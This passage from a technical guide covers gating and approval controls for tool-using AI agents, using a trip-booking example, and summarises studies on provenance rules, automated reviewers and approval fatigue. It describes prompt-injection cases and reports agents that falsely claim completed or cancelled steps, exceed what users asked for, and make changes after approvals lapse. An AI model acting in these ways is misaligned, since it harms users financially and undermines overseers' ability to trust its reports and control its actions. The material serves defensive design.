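| Agent proposes hotel, €390 | €810 | Allow | €420 | €390 |
| Hotel's server times out | | | €420 | €390 |
| Agent proposes another hotel, €390 | €1,200 | Reject | €420 | €390 |

After the timeout, the harness cannot determine whether the hotel took the booking. If the gate counted the missing answer as a failure, it would count only €420 as spent and allow the second hotel. The user might then have two rooms and a bill of €1,200. If the gate counted the booking as paid but the hotel had never received it, the agent would have €90 left for a room instead of €480, and the gate would refuse the second hotel. Keeping the amount pending also blocks the second hotel for a while, but the harness can release the money once it confirms that no booking exists.

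Reserving money when the gate allows a call also helps if the model requests several calls at once. Two bookings of €500 and €450 would each pass if the gate checked both against a total of €0. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline tests, about a third of the turns with tool calls contained more than one call, although the policy forbade it.

The gate can store the total or recalculate it from the recorded events at each call. FORGE recalculates it. For example, one of its rules for coding agents adds up the lines changed since the last passing scan and blocks further edits once the sum exceeds 1,000. Recalculating makes corrections easier, because a harness that records a refund doesn't also have to adjust a separate counter.

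### Where a value came from

A value's provenance is the user message or tool result that supplied it. The gate can record provenance in a table that links each argument to an earlier event. For example, if the agent proposes an invitation with two recipients, the table would link each recipient to the message or result that supplied it.

| Value in the call | Event that supplied it | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
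| Travel dates | The airline's confirmation | Yes |
| Colleague's address | The user's first message | Yes |
| Second address | A hotel description in the search results | No |

Under this rule, every recipient must come from the user or the user's address book. The gate therefore rejects the second address even if the hotel printed it innocently, and doesn't have to detect whether the hotel's text is malicious.

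Kekatos and colleagues measured how much provenance helps by applying rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. A rule that flagged every bank transfer caught 79% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o but also flagged 44% of the legitimate banking runs. A provenance rule that flagged only transfers to unfamiliar payees caught 70% and flagged 24%. There were only 25 legitimate runs, so these false-alarm rates are rough. But in 700 legitimate runs from all the recorded models, the provenance rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for email recipients made a smaller difference, lowering false alarms from 15% to 11% and detection from 43% to 39%.

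A false-alarm rate of 24% is still too high for a gate that blocks payments automatically. People sometimes pay new suppliers, and a record of past payees cannot show whether the user intended such a payment.

### Facts the gate can trust

These records are useless if the gate fills them from the model's own account. A false statement that the hotel is booked would let the agent send the invitation, and a false statement that the booking was cancelled would let it spend the same €390 again. Models produced such false statements in the tests with refused changes. FORGE's rule for coding agents therefore checks the scanner's output for a pass and ignores the agent's account of it. The NOMOS gates of Yu and colleagues follow the same principle.

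*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lets users establish their choices and consent, but requires a tool result for any fact that decides eligibility. For example, a customer's word is enough to select a seat, but the agent needs a tool result to confirm that they are entitled to a refund. When simulated customers made false claims to obtain forbidden changes, they succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20% against the same agent without *POLICYGUIDE*. The test covered only 20 airline tasks, with four attempts at each.

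The gate also cannot accept text as a tool result just because it looks like one. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text resembling an account or contact record defeated a simple provenance rule in more than 90% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. They then accepted a value only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attacks they tested without adding false alarms or missing other attacks. It does not help if the attacker controls the service that answers the lookup.

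Checking a rule also depends on what the harness records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined recorded an approval, so a rule requiring approval before payment would flag every payment. The runs also had no timestamps, so a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested. In the older customer-service benchmark τ-bench, about half the runs contained the user's permission before the first change. The researchers propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data and an identifier for any approval.

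### One check over the whole history

Order, totals and provenance can share one procedure. If H is the list of events so far and c is the proposed call, the gate allows c only if H followed by c satisfies every rule. At each new call:

1. The harness pauses the call and makes sure that all earlier results are in the record.
2. The gate adds the proposed call to a temporary copy of the history.
3. It checks every rule against this longer history and rejects the call if any rule fails.
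4. If all the rules hold, the harness runs the call and adds the real result to the permanent record.

For the €490 hotel, the temporary history contains the confirmed flight and the proposed room. Their total is €910, so the budget check fails. The hotel never receives the request, and the permanent history still shows €420 spent.

Some rules can't be checked this way at a single call. Suppose the agent must tell the colleague if it cancels the flight. It breaks this rule only if it cancels the flight and finishes without telling the colleague, because until then it could still send the message. Agent-C, the system built by Kamath and colleagues, therefore also checks the history when the model tries to end the run.

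Agent-C passes the rules and the history to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. On τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, since a call that breaks a written rule never runs. More usefully, the agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

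### FORGE: tracking what influenced each call

FORGE, first published in February 2026, stores the history as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point, and an arrow connects it to any later event it may have influenced. The operator writes rules in Datalog, a database language that can follow these arrows through any number of steps. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a confidential file may have influenced the email.

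Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted 164 tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

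In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117 combinations, it was 84.8% with and without FORGE.

These figures cover all of FORGE's rules, many of which have little to do with sequence. Still, of the 246 calls FORGE blocked, 85 lacked an earlier lookup, login or consent, and 15 were attempts to change an order that an earlier change had locked. Ordinary scoring can miss such violations. In 17 of the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks because the final database was correct. These early lookups were rare and did no obvious harm, but skipping a required step would matter more before a payment.

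A typical policy decision took less than a thousandth of a second, and enforcing the policy raised the average cost of an airline run from 25.7 cents to 26.6. But someone still has to write the rules. When Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy, two of five translations did as well as the handwritten rules on three test tasks, but the worst succeeded in only 10 of 15 runs. One faulty rule refused too many cancellations, but it looked correct because the examples used to check it included no cancellation that should have been allowed.

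### PolicyGuide: following the whole workflow

A gate can reject a booking because a step is missing, but only after the agent has skipped it. PolicyGuide, published in August 2026, tries to prevent skipped steps by telling the agent what to do next.

In PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 first turns the written policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are questions to the user, lookups, decisions and permissions to write. The airline graph has 158 nodes. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the graph. Each time the user sends a message, a second language model reads the conversation and moves forward from the stored position until it reaches a requirement that the conversation doesn't satisfy. It then tells the agent to complete that requirement. In one example, a user asks to book a flight and the agent immediately tries to make the reservation. PolicyGuide sends the agent back to ask for the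 customer's ID, then takes it through the profile, the flight search, payment and confirmation before allowing the booking.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, which uses a model to check each write call. GPT 5.4 attempted each task four times, and the table shows how often all four attempts succeeded. The second column shows how many of the policy's requirements make one action depend on the outcome of another.

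| Domain | Requirements that depend on order | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 2 of 43 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 1 of 28 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 27 of 50 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain is in telecom, where the agent must diagnose a fault, have the customer try a repair and check whether it worked. A gate on write calls can miss mistakes in this process because the customer makes many of the changes on their own phone. In the airline and retail tasks, the difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard could be due to chance. A conference trip with five calls resembles the airline tasks, so the operator would probably gain little from a full workflow graph.

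Even with the graph, the agent needs help to track its place in it. On 40 telecom tasks, an agent with the graph in its prompt had a success rate of 32.5% on the same measure, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On 40 retail tasks, the success rate fell from 57.5% with no guard to 35.0% with the graph in the prompt.

PolicyGuide also helped the agent follow the required steps more often. With it, the agent reached the right result in 142 of 160 telecom runs, but followed every required step in only 90 of those. The unguarded agent did both in 28 runs.

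All this costs more and takes longer than a gate in code. The second model added $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations took more than five times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to 194. PolicyGuide also can't guarantee that a forbidden write won't run. After it intercepts one, it allows further attempts until the user's next message so that the agent doesn't get stuck. In a test that forced the agent to repeat refused writes, all 182 repeats went through. For the non-refundable flight, the operator would still need a gate that blocks every attempt.

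### When the agent has to look things up

The most cautious provenance rule blocks every consequential call after the agent has read untrusted text. In the trip example, the agent reads hotel descriptions at the third step, so this rule would block both the hotel booking and the invitation. FORGE's graph doesn't avoid this problem by itself, because it treats each model reply as dependent on the whole conversation before it. Everything after a hotel description is therefore treated as possibly influenced by it.

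Palumbo and colleagues compared this cautious rule with one that checks the source of individual arguments. They ran both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. In all the conditions shown here, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less likely to succeed.

| Extra control | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
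|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tools limited to those the task seems to need | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| No consequential calls after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check the source of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Checking arguments recovers much of the lost work with almost the same protection, but the agent's task completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no extra control. Limiting the tools lowers the rate by half as much and stops most attacks. The stricter rules make sense mainly where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

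FORGE's argument rule can accept some values that the agent had to look up. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the gate itself finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent chose the same one. The gate could check a request for the cheapest hotel in the same way. However, the version that Palumbo and colleagues tested did not cover choices by price limit and rating, and without the repeated request, three attacks made the agent book a hotel the user hadn't asked for. The gate also had no control over the agent's final answer, so an attack could still make the agent recommend a particular hotel.

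*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to find the target of an action in outside material. ActGov reduces each call and its history to a fixed set of labels, such as where an argument came from and whether an earlier step still needs approval. A language model fills in the labels that require reading, and code applies the rules. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov reduced successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but completed tasks also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. With Qwen3.6-flash, the agent completed as many ordinary tasks with ActGov as without it.

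Two stricter defences, CaMeL and ACE, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models tested. The researchers had adapted CaMeL to their setup, which may explain part of its failure, but both designs also restrict what an agent can do with information it finds along the way. When the researchers applied ActGov rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks.

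For the trip, the operator can set a different requirement for each argument. The hotel's identifier may come from a search the agent actually ran, if the price and cancellation terms in the result meet the user's conditions. An invitation's recipient must come from the user or the address book. If the agent finds the conference organiser's address on a web page and has a good reason to write to it, the gate can return "ask" and let a person decide.

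## Where to ask for approval, and how well approval works

When a gate returns "ask", the harness holds the call until a person or an automated reviewer decides. The operator chooses which calls need approval. If too few do, the agent can make a bad purchase that nobody has looked at, but people who get too many prompts may stop reading them and approve the bad purchase anyway.

### Four ways to place the prompts

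For the conference trip, the operator could ask for approval of every call, every write, only irreversible writes, or the whole plan.

| Rule | Prompts | What the user decides on |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 5 | Each search, the flight, the hotel, the invitation |
| Every write | 3 | The flight, the hotel, the invitation |
| Irreversible writes only | 2 | The flight, the invitation |
| The plan, after both searches | 1 | All three writes together |

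The searches change nothing, so asking the user to approve them wastes the user's attention. Skipping approval for the hotel booking is also reasonable, because the user can cancel the room for free if someone notices a mistake before the deadline.

A rough formula for the value of a prompt is

chance that the call is wrong × chance that the person notices × loss avoided − cost of the interruption.

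Suppose 2% of the proposed flights are wrong and the user catches half of them. The prompt saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × €420 = €4.20 per trip and takes perhaps half a minute to read. For the refundable hotel, the prompt saves only the few minutes needed to cancel a wrong booking, so it is barely worth the time it takes to read. If the user has stopped reading carefully and catches only 5% of wrong flights, the flight prompt saves €0.42 per trip.

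### Search first, then ask once

In the original order, the agent books the flight before it searches for hotels. The user therefore has to approve a non-refundable €420 without knowing whether any room is available for the remaining €480. Searches are read calls, so the agent can do both of them first:

1. Search for flights and choose one without booking it.
2. Search for hotels on the dates of that flight.
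3. Show the user the complete proposal and ask for approval.
4. If the user approves, book the flight, book the hotel and send the invitation.

The prompt at step 3 can show the exact flight and its non-refundable fare, the hotel and its cancellation deadline, the total of €810, and the invitation with its recipient. The user can also weigh the parts against each other, for example by choosing a more expensive flight and a cheaper room. But fares can change while the user is deciding, so the approval has to specify the price it covers.

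Approving a plan before the searches is much less useful, because the plan doesn't yet contain a flight or a hotel. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither. Of those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Editing helped with one flawed plan, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans.

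Checking steps helped most when the task was to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users could check the steps, success rose from 6% to 23%, which is still low. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the reason the plan didn't help still applies, because a wrong choice of itinerary shows up only once there are itineraries to choose from.

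On longer tasks, a check partway through can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checks to minimise the user's expected time. With a late check, the user may have to search many steps for the first error and then wait while the agent repeats everything after it. Checking after every step avoids this but constantly interrupts the user. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the calculated checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, while those with a late error took 4.5% more.

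Those participants were checking steps the agent had already carried out and could repeat. With a non-refundable flight, the check has to come before the purchase. Zhou and colleagues count only time as a loss. They suggest that future systems require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

A system can also let the agent work freely and hold back its changes until the user has reviewed them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that does this for coding agents and asks during the task only about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual prompts and matched their 99% success rate. The travel agent can keep the invitation as a draft until the user reviews it, but it can't do the same with the flight unless the airline offers to hold a seat.

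### Tiers of risk, and prompts that nobody answers

Amazon's cloud division sets out a scheme for deciding which calls need a person in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*.

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching for flights | None |
| Low-risk write | Adding a private calendar entry | One reviewer |
| Higher-risk write | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | Stricter: one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel |

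The examples in the first two rows are illustrations, while those in the last row are AWS's own. On the conference trip, both bookings are payments and the invitation goes to another person, so all three writes could fall into the top tier. Sorting calls by risk would then require as many prompts as asking about every write, whereas searching first reduces the prompts from three to one.

AWS advises operators to assign the tiers with fixed rules and not to rely on a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could cause the model to rate a payment as low-risk. Reviewers should be able to see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences.

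In case nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends a time limit, after which the system asks a second reviewer, escalates to a manager or falls back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. If the travel agent asks once after both searches and the user doesn't answer, they have no bookings and at worst face a higher fare the next day. If it asks before each write in the original order, the user might approve the flight and then lose their phone signal, so they would have paid for a flight but have no hotel.

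### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides detailed evidence on approval. Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its older manual mode, it asks the developer for approval before many of these actions. In auto mode, a language model reviews the actions instead, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the others run. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans.

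Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate could also be high because most commands are safe and deserve approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single action, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, which is clearer evidence that people find the prompts tiresome.

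Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated reviewer. The table fills in the remaining combinations from the published totals.

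| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone, so a second check adds very little when the person doing it isn't reading closely.

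The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

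### How the automated reviewer works, and when it gives up

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer. That version receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't talk it into approving a call, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it directly. A quick first pass flags calls, erring towards caution, and a slower pass rechecks the flagged calls using step-by-step reasoning.

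The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second pass reduced this to 0.4%, but the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

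When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no one is available to approve actions, the process ends instead.

These limits keep an agent from trying variations of a blocked call until one gets through, and they rarely interrupt legitimate work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before its twentieth false block. Three false blocks in a row could be more common than that rate suggests, because an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar.

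The trip has only three writes, so a limit of twenty blocks is unlikely to matter. A travel operator could reasonably send even the first blocked purchase to the user, since such prompts would be rare and could include the reviewer's objection.

### From dangerous commands to bookings

An operator can't use the 13.6% figure to predict how many wrong flights travellers would catch. The testers were reviewing commands in an environment that wasn't theirs, where a mistake wouldn't affect them. Travellers are spending their own money and know which week the conference is. They would also see one to three prompts instead of dozens, so even the 17% that testers caught early in a session may be too low an estimate for bookings.

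Other differences make bookings harder to check. Each session contained one obviously dangerous command, while a flight in the wrong week looks like any other flight. Dangerous proposals may also be much rarer in normal use than one per session, which gives people less reason to stay alert. The fall in detection over a session is more likely to apply to bookings than the exact rates are, especially when one employee approves bookings for a whole company.

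The automated reviewer's 89% doesn't transfer directly either, because Anthropic designed the reviewer to block destructive actions and data leaks. A similar reviewer could compare the dates in the booking call with the conference dates if the user's request gives them, but it never receives dates that appear only in an email the agent has read. It also can't check the fare against the airline's search results, which an ordinary gate in code can do.

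### What the prompt shows

Reviewers can catch a mistake only if the approval prompt shows them the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies violations that become visible only across several steps. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

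The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen designed for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call awaiting approval. It also gives a short statement of the combined effect, in this case that the file comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the recorded events that support it. The reviewer is left to judge whether the call breaks the restriction.

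Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler screens. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of the four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
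| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens show the same facts, so any difference in their results comes from the arrangement. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% came from showing reviewers the facts in either arrangement.

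Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the short description, because participants had more to read. That hardly matters for a single prompt about a €810 trip, but it would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts. Participants also refused more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information. Half of the requests were malicious, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People who rarely see a malicious request may be less careful.

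The ledger didn't help participants catch violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a connection.

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a working system has to produce them itself. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor behind the ledger separately, without people. The monitor records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files come from which sources. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests.

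When the monitor could also block calls, two small models carried out far fewer forbidden actions. In 120 attacked runs, the number fell from 52 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 for Qwen3-8B. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These results depend on complete records, because the monitor's detection of violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 64% when some events were missing.

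For the trip, the equivalent of the ledger is an approval prompt that shows the user's words, "at most €900", next to the total of €810. It would also mark the flight as non-refundable and show that the colleague's address came from the user's first message. The harness should fill in these facts from its own records, as it does for the gate.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid some prompts by setting rules before the agent starts, such as "never delete anything". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

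Participants in one group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

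| Group | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's rate, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, but excluding those participants gave a similar result.

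Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked two excess actions without stopping anything the tasks required, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

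The experiment can't show why these participants approved so much, because they saw an excess action only if their own rule sent it to them, so their prompts weren't directly comparable with those of the other groups. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In each group, 84% to 100% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. They hadn't requested the call, but many travellers might welcome it.

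Showing fewer prompts did not by itself improve decisions. The automated-review group saw the same seven excess actions as the first group, with eight fewer routine prompts. It approved 46% of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter much, but the result suggests that an operator can't fix careless approval just by removing harmless prompts.

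More specific rules might settle more decisions. The traveller could allow refundable hotels under €400 and still require a prompt for every non-refundable fare. Some systems could infer such rules from earlier approvals, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that decisions depended on the action's risk, its fit with the task and the setting. A user may also have approved five hotels because they were tired. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A traveller who dislikes the hotel needs a way to ask for another one without cancelling the trip.

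### A person or an automated reviewer

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people must remain part of these decisions. Their main reason is that an automated reviewer compares each action with the user's request, and requests leave a lot out. If a traveller hasn't mentioned that they can't leave before nine, no model, however capable, can infer it from the request. A person can state a limit or approve an action directly, so no model has to infer what they want. They add that an automated reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it in the same way as the agent.

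Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice to support their case. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked users for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on a model that checks actions against the user's intent. This evidence soon became outdated. Four months later, Anthropic announced that such a check would become the default in Claude Code, and in October it extended auto mode to most of its Claude apps on the same kinds of plan.

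The case for automated review is that people don't pay enough attention to prompts for human approval to work as intended. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it didn't get worse over a long session. Automated review also removes the constant interruptions that lead people to turn prompts off. Attackers may try to manipulate a reviewer by planting text in web pages and files, but Anthropic's reviewer never receives those pages and files.

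Wang and colleagues agree that approval fatigue is a serious problem, but they would redesign the prompts to address it. They compare approval prompts with browser security warnings, which most users ignored until researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default. The results for the Cumulative Consent Ledger give this approach some support. People approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen gave them the facts, though they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

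Defenders of automated review don't claim that it can replace a careful person everywhere. Anthropic says its reviewer may be a step backwards for users who examine each action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. It compares the reviewer with the average user, who has many prompts to get through.

A traveller who gets one prompt is closer to the careful user than to the average one, so the trip can use both kinds of review. A gate in code can check the price and the budget, and an automated reviewer can stop a write the traveller didn't request, such as buying a lounge pass. The traveller decides whether the flight times and hotel are acceptable and whether to tell the colleague about the trip yet. If the agent asks for approval after both searches and before the first booking, the traveller can say no without losing money.

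## Making sure what runs is what was approved

Suppose the user approves the whole trip, including the non-refundable flight at €420. The run pauses while the user decides, and by the time the harness sends the booking, the fare has risen to €455. The budget gate lets the booking through because €455 plus €390 for the hotel is €845, which is within budget. But the user agreed to pay €420, so the harness also has to compare the booking with the approval.

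*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which what ran was not what had been approved. The vendors have since fixed all of these flaws. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action, such as the contents of a script the user had approved. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the approval didn't cover what ran. For example, one approval prompt left out some of the command's arguments.

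### An exact price or a limit

The harness can tie the approval to the exact arguments of the call, so that if any of them change, the booking goes back to the user. European rules for online payments work this way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a customer uses to confirm a payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Alternatively, the user can approve a limit, such as "this flight, for up to €440".

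| Fare when the harness sends the booking | Approval for exactly €420 | Approval for up to €440 |
|---|---|---|
| €410 | Ask again | Book |
| €420 | Book | Book |
| €432 | Ask again | Book |
| €455 | Ask again | Ask again |

Both approvals stop the €455 booking. The exact one also interrupts the user over an extra €12, or even a saving of €10.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off on infrastructure tasks, such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. A version check stops a write if the record has changed since the agent read it. A condition check stops it only if a fact that matters for safety has changed. In 1,600 scripted cases with a harmless change, the version check blocked 80% of the writes and the condition check blocked none. Neither check let through a write that was unsafe under the conditions the researchers had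 declared, but the condition check missed all five hazards they added outside those conditions.

A price limit has the same weakness. An approval for "up to €440" still allows the €432 fare if it no longer includes a suitcase. The approval should fix everything else the user saw, including the flight, passenger, baggage and refund terms, and let only the price vary.

The approved values, like the gate's other facts, should come from the harness's own records. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a version check that used the version number in the model's proposal allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because the models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen. When the harness kept the number instead, the check allowed no unsafe writes, though all the models in this comparison were small.

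Neither kind of approval helps if nothing checks the price. Some booking tools may take only a flight number and a passenger, so the call at €455 would be identical to the one the user approved. With such a tool, the harness has to fetch the fare again just before it sends the booking. A tool that accepts a maximum price is better, because the airline can refuse the sale if the fare is too high, and the fare can't change between the last check and the sale.

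### What an approval can be tied to

The price is only one of the things that can change during a pause. Each tie in the table prevents a different failure.

| Tie | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Tool | The agent uses approval for a hotel to book a flight |
| Arguments | The agent books a different flight, or the same one at €455 |
| State of the task | The hotel sells out while the user is deciding, and the agent still buys the flight |
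| Policy version | The employer bans non-refundable fares, and the agent still buys one |
| Expiry | The agent uses Monday's approval on Friday, after the user has made other plans |
| Single use | The agent buys a second ticket on the same approval |

Wang and colleagues found that some products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool and not to the literal command. This is too broad for a purchase, because approving a flight-booking tool would cover any flight at any price.

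Santos-Grueiro also requires a single approval to satisfy every condition. Suppose the user approves the flight at €420, approves it again at €455, and then withdraws the second approval. If a gate checks each condition separately, the first approval could satisfy the check for a live approval of this flight, and the second could satisfy the check for an approval at the current price of €455. Both checks would pass even though no live approval covers that price.

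The model can't replace this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed while the agent was working. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that its provider refused.

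| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

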